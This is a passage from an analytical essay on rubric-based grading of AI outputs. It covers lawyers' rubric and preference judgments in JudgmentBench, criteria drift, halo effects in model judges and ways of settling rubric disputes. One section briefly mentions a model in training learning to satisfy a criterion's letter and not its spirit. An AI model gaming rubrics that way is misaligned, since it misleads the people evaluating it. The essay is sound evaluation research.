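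Among all 144 residents in the emergency course, the checklist's correlation with the global rating was 0.19. The checklist was too unreliable to correlate strongly with anything, so the low correlation doesn't show that the global rating captured something the checklist missed.

*Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* repeats the common criticism that checklists reward thoroughness instead of competence. A novice who performs every step badly can score as well as an expert. The researchers therefore also rated coordination, grace, dexterity and timing. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because of a similar problem.

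### Lawyers' preferences and rubric scores

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with direct preferences for AI-written legal work. The study recruited 51 lawyers, 11 from two large US firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. Their median experience was 10 years. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection from the legal AI company Harvey, and included outlining a reply brief and advising a client on what it may do before a merger closes. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and others had reviewed it.

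Legal work of this kind has no answer key, so the researchers varied the quality of the outputs on purpose. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level. Each lawyer used the rubric to score one output from each level on one task, then compared three outputs, again one from each level, in pairs on the next task, with no ties allowed. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in total.

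| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the lawyer favoured the output meant to be better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubric figure in the first row counts a tie as half correct. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubric scores barely reflected the intended order.

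The rank correlation is 1 when all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. The figure of 0.908 overstates how reliable individual lawyers were. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better output, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't improve a rubric's results in the same way if its average scores don't rise with quality.

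Most criteria didn't distinguish excellent outputs from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two one criterion at a time, they earned equal points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent output earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria did match one of the six qualities meant to differ between the levels. But most of those 67 concerned completeness, so the rubrics may have covered depth and nuance too thinly.

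Penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rubric rankings, but they reversed the order of excellent and intermediate outputs when GPT-5.4 did the grading. GPT-5.4 gave excellent outputs more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their net scores were slightly lower.

Length makes the lawyers' preferences harder to interpret. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output meant to be better was also longer. Twelve lawyers therefore returned for 300 more comparisons. The researchers kept each excellent output and regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent output by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs before the change and 43.7% after it.

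Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after = 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. Under this model, lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. That is only about 3 points above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric scores came from the original outputs, where length may have helped too. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, since a longer memo may contain more useful analysis and the regenerated outputs may have been better than the originals.

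It is hard to say whether the lawyers agreed more when they scored outputs with a rubric or when they chose between two outputs. Agreement was 0.442 on the outputs that several lawyers scored with the same rubric. Hardly any two lawyers compared the same pair of outputs, so the researchers checked whether they favoured the same quality level, which two lawyers did 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer chose the better level 66.9% of the time and their errors were independent, two lawyers would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The preferences therefore show no sign of a shared standard beyond a general tendency to prefer the better, longer outputs.

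Yang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and that lawyers may recognise qualities such as persuasive force without being able to list them in advance. But comparisons helped lawyers with four to seven years' experience more than those with 20 years or more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unlisted expertise were the main reason. The less experienced group favoured the intended output 74.3% of the time in comparisons and 55.5% with rubrics, while the senior group favoured it 55.7% and 50.6% of the time. Senior lawyers may value things that the instructions for "excellent" work didn't mention, such as brevity.

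All eight model judges that the researchers tested also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, so graders can show this pattern without years of legal practice. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, chose the intended output 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics.

The lawyers applied rubrics to single outputs but gave overall judgments only on pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a rubric from the effect of judging outputs one at a time. Overall marks for single outputs would show how much of the difference comes from the rubrics themselves. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so none had the chance to accept a set of rubric verdicts but reject their total, as physician A did.

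### Criteria that change during grading

An expert may also reject a rubric's total score because reading the output has changed their idea of what a good output needs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Although people need criteria to grade outputs, the grading itself helps them work out what their criteria are.

The researchers observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selects automatic checks that match those grades. Nine industry practitioners used it in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. Most worked with a prompt that extracts names, such as company names, from 100 tweets.

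Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two people initially failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. This change may simply have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. Another person was unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable once the model had removed the hashtag symbol, a case the criterion didn't cover.

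One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Grades can therefore stay consistent even when the grader no longer believes in the standard behind them.

This small study relied mainly on what participants said and did while the researchers watched. Shankar and colleagues didn't test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

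*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examined drift more systematically, using outputs from 2024 models. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three prompts. They first saw only the prompt, then read three AI replies and added or revised criteria. Five language models followed the same steps.

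The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a reply was easy to understand until they had seen some replies, and then wrote an average of 4.2. The number of criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the 0.6 counts only new or revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that they abandoned the earlier ones.

Some of the additions addressed faults in the replies. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply recommended potentially harmful diets. Others reflected features the replies happened to have, as when a dietitian who had seen well-formatted replies asked for a bulleted list of foods. Criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike at this stage.

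Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this change in an expert's criteria is genuine drift or something closer to overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting a few examples so closely that the result fails on new ones. They can't tell from their study, because nobody applied the criteria to new replies. Researchers could settle it by checking whether the earlier or later criteria better predict the same expert's overall judgments of replies the expert hasn't seen. If the expert has learned something, the later criteria should do better.

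*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in training. The wording of a criterion stays the same, but its meaning shifts as the model's outputs change, for example because the model learns to satisfy the letter of the criterion and not its spirit. The survey proposes this measure:

drift = 1 − correlation between a criterion's current scores and its original scores

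Nobody has yet validated this correlation-based measure of drift, and it can't detect a uniform change in leniency. If a grader added 0.2 to every score, the correlation would stay at 1 and the measured drift at zero.

### Adding the missing criterion

A natural objection to Sadler is that an expert who can say what the rubric is missing can add it. For example, Physician A might realise that the AI's response gave the advice to call an ambulance too late, and add the criterion "urges emergency care in the first two sentences".

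People can write criteria for many qualities that might seem to be matters of overall judgment. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a method that compares outputs during training and adds criteria for the differences it finds. Many of the new criteria concerned practicality, causal reasoning or the use of evidence, and one penalised "over-specification and over-enumeration". A rubric that includes such criteria may still leave out other qualities.

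Interactions between qualities are harder for a rubric to handle. Suppose expert A likes replies that urge emergency care and, to a lesser extent, replies that reassure the patient, but dislikes replies that do both, because reassurance might persuade the patient to stay at home.

| Urges emergency care | Reassures the patient | A's overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
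| no | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 |

Urging emergency care adds 0.6 to the mark when there is no reassurance and 0.2 when there is, so no single weight fits both cases. A could fix this by adding a criterion worth −0.4 for undercutting the advice with reassurance, since 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. Some guidelines discourage criteria like this. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires that the score on one criterion not depend on the others.

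An expert can correct for an interaction between criteria only after noticing it. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 14 form 91, not counting groups of three or more. Sadler is right that nobody could write a criterion for every combination. But most pairs may not interact enough to matter, and none of the studies above measures how many do.

Experts can't write down all of their tacit knowledge, but researchers can still detect some of it. Hirota and colleagues' personalised judges learned something about experts' preferences without being given their reasons. Surface features of the text may also explain what feels like unspoken expertise. Yang and colleagues used features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings to predict the lawyers' preferences on new tasks, and scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a model that imitates an expert's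 preferences doesn't give anyone else a standard they can check.

Each criterion added to a rubric dilutes the others and may count the same quality twice. Sadler argues that the more finely markers divide a judgment, the harder it is to recombine the parts. A rubric can also narrow a grader's attention. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes how model judges with a rubric become more likely to overlook qualities that aren't on it. Adding criteria may therefore fill some gaps but make graders less likely to notice the ones that remain.

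### When the overall impression is at fault

An expert's overall judgment can be wrong too. The halo effect, which psychologists have studied in human ratings since at least 1920, can distort both the overall mark and the judgments of separate criteria.

Similar scores on different criteria may reflect real quality rather than a halo effect, because people who organise an essay well often write good sentences too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 model judges that mark essays, therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model accounted for real differences between essays. For the model judges, it averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 in one set of essays and 0.26 in another. These figures came from different scoring schemes, and the comparison between judges and humans reversed when both scored the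 same traits, so the audit provides no clear evidence that model judges are more prone to the halo effect than people.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdicts depend on the criterion. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama, two families of language models, and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. This could happen if the judge relied on a general impression of the reply, but also if the reversed criteria, which a small language model wrote, were faulty. Some unchanged verdicts may also have been correct, since a reply that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

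Asking a model judge about one criterion at a time, as in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), is only a partial remedy. The judge still reads the whole reply each time, so polished prose can affect its verdict on the facts.

The halo effect can also hide gaps in a rubric. If an examiner's general impression determines the verdict on every criterion, the total will match the overall judgment however poor the criteria are. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the global rating correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item competency scale. The two may measure the same skills, or the examiners may have let one impression determine both. Physician A, who accepts the verdicts but rejects the total, has at least judged the individual criteria separately from the overall quality.

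A could investigate the gap by picking the better reply from pairs that are similar in length and have identical verdicts on every criterion. If A's choices change when A judges the same pairs again weeks later, the rubric probably hasn't missed much. If A keeps choosing replies that put the urgent advice first, and still defends that preference when it is pointed out, the rubric should include a criterion for it. If the replies A prefers only have smoother prose, A may decide that the 0.8 was right.

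## Who settles a dispute about the rubric

If physician A adds a criterion about putting urgent advice first, physician B may object, and someone has to decide whether it stays. In the dispute over police bullets in Denver, splitting the judgment into parts helped people reach a decision, but that success also depended a lot on the circumstances.

### Facts and values in Denver

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how the argument stalled. The police chief wanted hollow-point bullets, which were said to flatten on impact and so stop an attacker more reliably and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets,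 officials ended up making claims about ballistics while the experts made policy.

Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name what mattered in a bullet (stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders) and ballistics experts rate the bullets on each criterion. They then combined the ratings with equal weights. The police department and the city council both accepted the resulting recommendation.

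In rubric terms, the policymakers wrote the criteria and the experts judged how well the bullets met them. They could divide the work this way because a bullet's physical effects don't depend on anyone's opinion of the police, and the policymakers could say what they wanted without knowing any ballistics.

The physics also helped, because stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound, and danger to bystanders on how far the bullet penetrates. A new bullet could therefore improve on the old one in both respects. If every gain in stopping power had put bystanders at more risk, the choice would have depended on how much weight to give each concern, and ballistics experts couldn't have settled that.

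Adelman later concluded that policymakers should be responsible for judging what ought to be, and technical experts for judging what is or will be. In HealthBench, the physicians who write the criteria make both kinds of judgment. A criterion like "Uses plain words" also requires both, because a grader has to read the wording and decide how plain it needs to be.

Rewriting a criterion can separate a dispute over facts from one over values. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. The claim includes a quantity but no specific harm to look for, and it is very hard to show that something has no effect at all. "Uses plain words" is similarly vague, but a grader can check whether a reply "explains every medical term it uses." The physicians can then argue separately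 about whether a good reply has to do that.

Some benchmarks label criteria as objective or subjective. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, with 4,014 criteria. Annotators gave each criterion one of these labels, recorded whether the user had explicitly asked for it, and weighted it from 0 to 1. Their instructions were to prefer objective criteria and to keep unavoidable matters of taste for optional aspects. But the label "objective" covers only the judgment of whether an output meets the criterion, and the criterion's weight is still a value judgment.

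### Settling it by agreement or authority

Suppose five physicians write a rubric for the chest pain reply. They all accept three equally weighted criteria, and the reply meets them all. Three physicians also want the reply to ask about pain in the arm or jaw, while the other two think such questions delay the call for an ambulance. The reply doesn't ask, so adding this criterion at the same weight lowers its score from 1.00 to 0.75.

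One solution is to keep only the criteria that nearly everyone supports, as HealthBench does for its consensus criteria. If the rule requires four votes out of five, the question about the arm or jaw is dropped, and the reply scores 1.00. The remaining criteria are hard to dismiss as one person's taste, but a reader of the published rubric would think the physicians had agreed.

The result also depends on who sits on the panel. If its five members are a random sample of physicians, the chance that a criterion survives is:

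| Share of all physicians who want the criterion | Chance of at least four votes out of five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 90% | 92% |

A criterion that 70% of physicians want has little better than an even chance of being included, so two panels could easily publish different "consensus" rubrics. Requiring agreement also tends to select basic requirements, on which recent models already get close to full marks.

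Another solution is to let one person decide, as when a paper's author signs off a PaperBench rubric. This is quick, the rubric reflects one coherent view, and an identifiable person is responsible for it. But whether the reply scores 1.00 or 0.75 then depends on who that person is, and readers can't tell whether the decision was obvious or whether most colleagues would have decided differently.

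A second reviewer limits this power, but only in the cases they review. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. A physician other than the author reviewed every case. Senior clinicians then audited a random sample of about 20% of the cases left after screening, and cases that failed were revised or removed. An odd requirement that got past the physician therefore had about a four in five chance of avoiding the audit.

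### Appealing to clinical guidelines

The five physicians could also look for evidence outside the panel. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence. They argue that this may make regional biases and individual physicians' habits the standard for everyone. They think the problem is worst in poorer countries, because benchmarks include little about neglected tropical diseases and guidelines from one region may not suit another.

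HealthBench's physicians had practised in 60 countries. That range should reduce regional bias across the benchmark, but it doesn't help much with any single conversation, because each conversation has only one rubric.

Mutisya and colleagues propose linking criteria to clinical practice guidelines, which professional bodies write to advise doctors on treatment. The guidelines would carry version numbers, draw on systematic reviews, and include ratings from GRADE, a system for grading the certainty of evidence. Criteria with better evidence would count for more, and an override would apply when a guideline didn't fit the patient's circumstances. They would also use later outcomes as feedback, and would keep HealthBench's open rubrics and physician involvement.

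A physician who objected to a criterion could then look up the guideline behind it and challenge the evidence. When a guideline changed, the benchmark's maintainers would know which criteria to review. Version numbers would show whether a model's score dropped because the model got worse or because the standard changed.

But guidelines conflict too. The main American cardiology guideline defines high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while its European counterpart uses 140/90. Benchmark designers would have to choose one or make the correct answer depend on where the patient lives. Guidelines also leave gaps. One may recommend urgent assessment for a patient with chest pain without specifying whether a chatbot should ask about jaw pain first. And the people who write guidelines have to weigh benefits against harms, so citing one partly means relying on a different panel's value judgment.

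Weighting criteria by evidence can also make a disagreement look smaller without resolving it. Suppose the maintainers halve the weight of every criterion that lacks strong evidence, and only "urges emergency care" has it. For the original two physicians, the marks become:

physician A = (0.5 + 0.15) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.15) = 0.87

physician B = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.67

The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20, although neither physician has changed their mind. Plain words now count for less because of a lack of research, no matter how much patients care about them.

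Something called a guideline may also be an opinion. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) presents VerClin, a system that matches medical cases to formal rules before answering. Its developers extracted these "guidelines" from HealthBench's rubrics, excluding the test conversations. A requirement that a physician wrote for one conversation can therefore become a rule for others. However, VerClin uses several AI agents to check whether a matched rule applies to the case, which serves a similar purpose to the override that Mutisya and colleagues want.

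Physicians' actual practice is another kind of outside evidence. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and had an independent group of physicians grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set the minimum for any credit at 10:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

A reply that meets nine or fewer criteria earns 0, one that meets 10 earns 0.05, and one that meets all 30 earns 1. Basing the minimum on physicians' answers prevents the rubric's writers from setting it far above what physicians write. But the median answer met only nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score 0. The minimum also depends on which physicians took part, and 80 of the 135 who wrote or graded answers were residents, who are still in specialist training.

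### Discussing it, and agreeing to disagree

The physicians could instead explain their reasons to one another and then vote again. The two who object to the question about the jaw might accept it if the reply asks only after telling the patient to call an ambulance. That criterion would be better than the one either side started with.

Discussion won't always end this way. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied this with online workers who classified short texts, for example as sarcastic or not. Each disputed case went to groups of three in which one person dissented. The groups discussed it by text in two rounds, and then each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The third option let people finish without pretending to agree.

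The workers also chose reasons for the disagreement from a list, such as a fuzzy definition, missing context, an easily overlooked detail or a matter of taste. Schaekermann and colleagues found that whether a group resolved a case depended partly on these reasons, and also on how much and how well its members discussed it. The same list would be useful in disputes about rubrics. A grader can point out an overlooked sentence, and a rubric author can reword a fuzzy criterion, but neither step would settle a difference in taste.

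*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton et al., 2019) applied the approach to medicine. Thirty-six experts adjudicated 4,543 disputed segments of sleep recordings, assigning each to one of five sleep stages. The task has long and complex guidelines, yet earlier research had found average agreement between two experts as low as 82.6%. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines affected whether experts disagreed at first and whether they later resolved the disagreement. Some revisions were large enough to affect measurements doctors use to choose treatment.

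In the team's early trials, three sleep technologists met in person and talked mainly about the guidelines, but the most dominant member or the apparent expert sometimes swayed the others. The team therefore hid people's identities in the online version and asked them to tie their reasons to specific guideline rules. Some disagreements disappeared without argument when the technologists changed how the recording was displayed. Graders who seem to have different standards may therefore only be looking at different things.

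"Irresolvable" in these studies means that people still disagreed after a limited discussion. More time or new evidence might have changed that. Agreement doesn't prove much either. The 2018 paper cites a study in which people moved closer together after being shown how their views differed on several decision criteria, sometimes because they genuinely agreed and sometimes to appease the others.

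If a benchmark publishes only the final labels, readers can't see where the experts disagreed or why they settled on each label. In the test used to choose LifeSearch's model judge, two or three experts gave verdicts on each of 402 criteria. They disagreed on 65 and settled every case by discussion. The best model judge matched 84.25% of the resulting labels, so it got about 63 wrong. Someone with only the final labels can't tell whether those errors were mostly on criteria that the experts had also found difficult or on ones that people found easy.

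### Keeping more than one rubric

The panel could also leave the dispute open and publish two rubrics. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews approaches that treat disagreement among annotators as information worth keeping. The reply would score 1.00 under the rubric that two physicians prefer and 0.75 under the one that three prefer. A second reply that asks about the jaw but uses unexplained jargon would score 0.67 and 0.75, respectively. The first reply wins under one rubric and ties under the other, so neither rubric gives a reason to prefer the second reply.

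Publishing both rubrics preserves the minority's view and shows which conclusions depend on it. But someone still has to choose whose rubrics to include, and a long list of scores may let readers quote whichever suits them. A hospital choosing one model would also need to decide which rubric fits its patients.

Two rubrics can also give different scores by chance. When one model rewrote rubrics for the same coding tasks in the Gerek study, a patch's score had a standard deviation of 0.081 across the rewrites. The difference between the scores from two such rubrics would have a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.081, or 0.11. If physicians' rubrics vary this much, a gap of 0.1 between two physicians' scores is weak evidence that they have different standards. Each physician would need to write more than one rubric for the same task to separate a difference in standards from chance variation.

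### Testing a criterion against real attempts

Some objections to a criterion can be tested. *RubricCraft* describes four faults that a rubric's author can see by applying the rubric to several attempts at the same task. In its example, a user wants a "Total" column added to a sales sheet and every other sheet left unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the correct numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

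| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas and a restyled heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a Total column | met | met | met |
| Calculates each total correctly | met | met | met |
| Leaves other sheets unmodified | met | met | unclear |

The rubric is incomplete because it gives the first two attempts the same score, although only the one with formulas will update if someone changes the sales figures. The last criterion is hard to check because it doesn't say whether restyling counts as a modification. The first two criteria don't distinguish between attempts, since every attempt meets them. This is only a warning sign, because a criterion about an essential safety rule should stay even if every attempt follows the rule. The rubric would have a fourth fault, unfairness, if it failed good attempts for lacking bold totals that the user never asked for.

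An AI agent then rewrites the faulty criteria. This partly automates criteria drift, in which people work out what they want by reading outputs. But comparing attempts can't show whether a difference matters. The paper assumes that this user wants totals that update, while someone archiving a finished quarter might prefer fixed numbers. The test for unfairness also needs someone to decide which attempts were good.

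The choice of attempts affects which faults turn up. Out of 259 rubrics, the process changed 30 when it used a single attempt and 29 when it used attempts from three models, but only 9 were in both groups. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs that only the three-model version had made, and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. One kind of bad repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement among attempts can mislead in the same way as agreement among graders.

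With the finished rubrics, 29.5% of the outputs that the benchmark's answers marked as clearly wrong still passed, compared with 42.6% with simple rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. The unrepaired first drafts did about as well as the finished rubrics, so the repairs don't explain the difference. The likely reasons are better writing instructions and access to the changes in the benchmark's correct spreadsheet. The benchmark's answers also contain errors, so some of the outputs that seemed to pass wrongly were probably right.

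How the judge saw the output also mattered, as it had for the sleep technologists. Recalculating each spreadsheet before grading, so the judge could see computed values, roughly halved how many verdicts changed when the judge graded again.

### Deciding before or after seeing the work

All of these methods can settle a criterion before anyone sees the output, but a panel can also leave the decision to the grader. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes the same choice in law. He defines a rule as a law whose content is fixed before people act, and a standard as one whose content is fixed afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, so a court only has to establish how fast the driver was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, so the court also has to decide what speed was excessive.

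(Kaplow's "standard" is a type of law, not a grader's view of what makes an output good.)

Rules cost more to write but usually less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. Suppose a rubric takes 20 hours to write and 5 minutes to apply, while a general instruction takes one hour to write but 30 minutes to apply. The rubric saves time once there are at least 46 outputs to grade:

(20 − 1) × 60 / (30 − 5) = 45.6

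Rubrics aren't always quicker to apply, though. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took more than twice as long to score an output with a rubric as to choose between two outputs. Kaplow's distinction between when a law is fixed and how detailed it is helps to explain this. A law can be fixed in advance and still be simple, like a speed limit. A long rubric takes time to apply because it is detailed, no matter when it was written.

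Writing a criterion in advance also doesn't make it a rule in Kaplow's sense. "Explains the method in detail" was on the Exposía instructors' list before they started, but they still had to decide while grading how much detail was enough.

A rule precise enough to prevent disagreement between graders will sometimes give the wrong result. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it catches conduct it shouldn't, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it should catch. The criterion "Urges emergency care in the first two sentences" would fail a good reply that opens with two short sentences of reassurance, and pass one that urges emergency care at once but then suggests waiting until morning. A grader with a general instruction could judge both replies sensibly, but another grader might judge them differently.

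Fixed rules also guide behaviour better than standards when people know the rules. Drivers can obey a speed limit because they can read it. PaperBench fixes its criteria in advance but hides them from the agent, so the rubric works like a rule for the judge and a standard for the agent. Developers who train a model on a published rubric give it a rule to follow, along with any mistakes the rule contains.

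### What outsiders need in order to object

Moving a dispute into a rubric can open it to challenge, because people can see the requirements and argue about them. It may also let the rubric's author decide the dispute, so that graders apply the author's opinion as though it were a neutral test. The same rubric can have both effects, and outsiders can check for them only as far as the developers' published material allows.

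| What the developers publish | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| Total scores | Which model came first |
| Criteria and weights | Which requirements count, and how much |
| Outputs and the verdict on each criterion | Whether a verdict is wrong, and whether other weights would change the ranking |
| Rejected criteria, votes and reasons | Whether the final list hides a dispute |
| Several independent rubrics for the same task | How much the score depends on who wrote the rubric |

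The claim about openness depends on the second and third rows. A physician who thinks a criterion deserves 3 points instead of 9 needs the weights to see the problem and the verdicts to calculate how much it changes the score. With LifeSearch's labels, a reader who has the verdicts could also remove every subjective criterion and recalculate the scores.

The claim about the author's power depends on the data in the last two rows, which developers seldom publish. OpenAI released enough of the physicians' verdicts for Borgohain and Mariathas to study disagreement over the consensus criteria. But each conversation has only one rubric, so nobody can calculate how a second physician's rubric would have changed the scores. The small BusinessCaseBench experiment, in which one answer scored 0% under one annotator and 100% under another, suggests the effect can be large.

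People who can object to a result can't always change it. In Denver, the city council could have rejected the bullet that the procedure recommended. A physician who disagrees with a HealthBench criterion can calculate and publish a different score, but OpenAI decides whether to change the official one. If a developer has already trained a model on that criterion, correcting the rubric won't change the model until someone retrains it.
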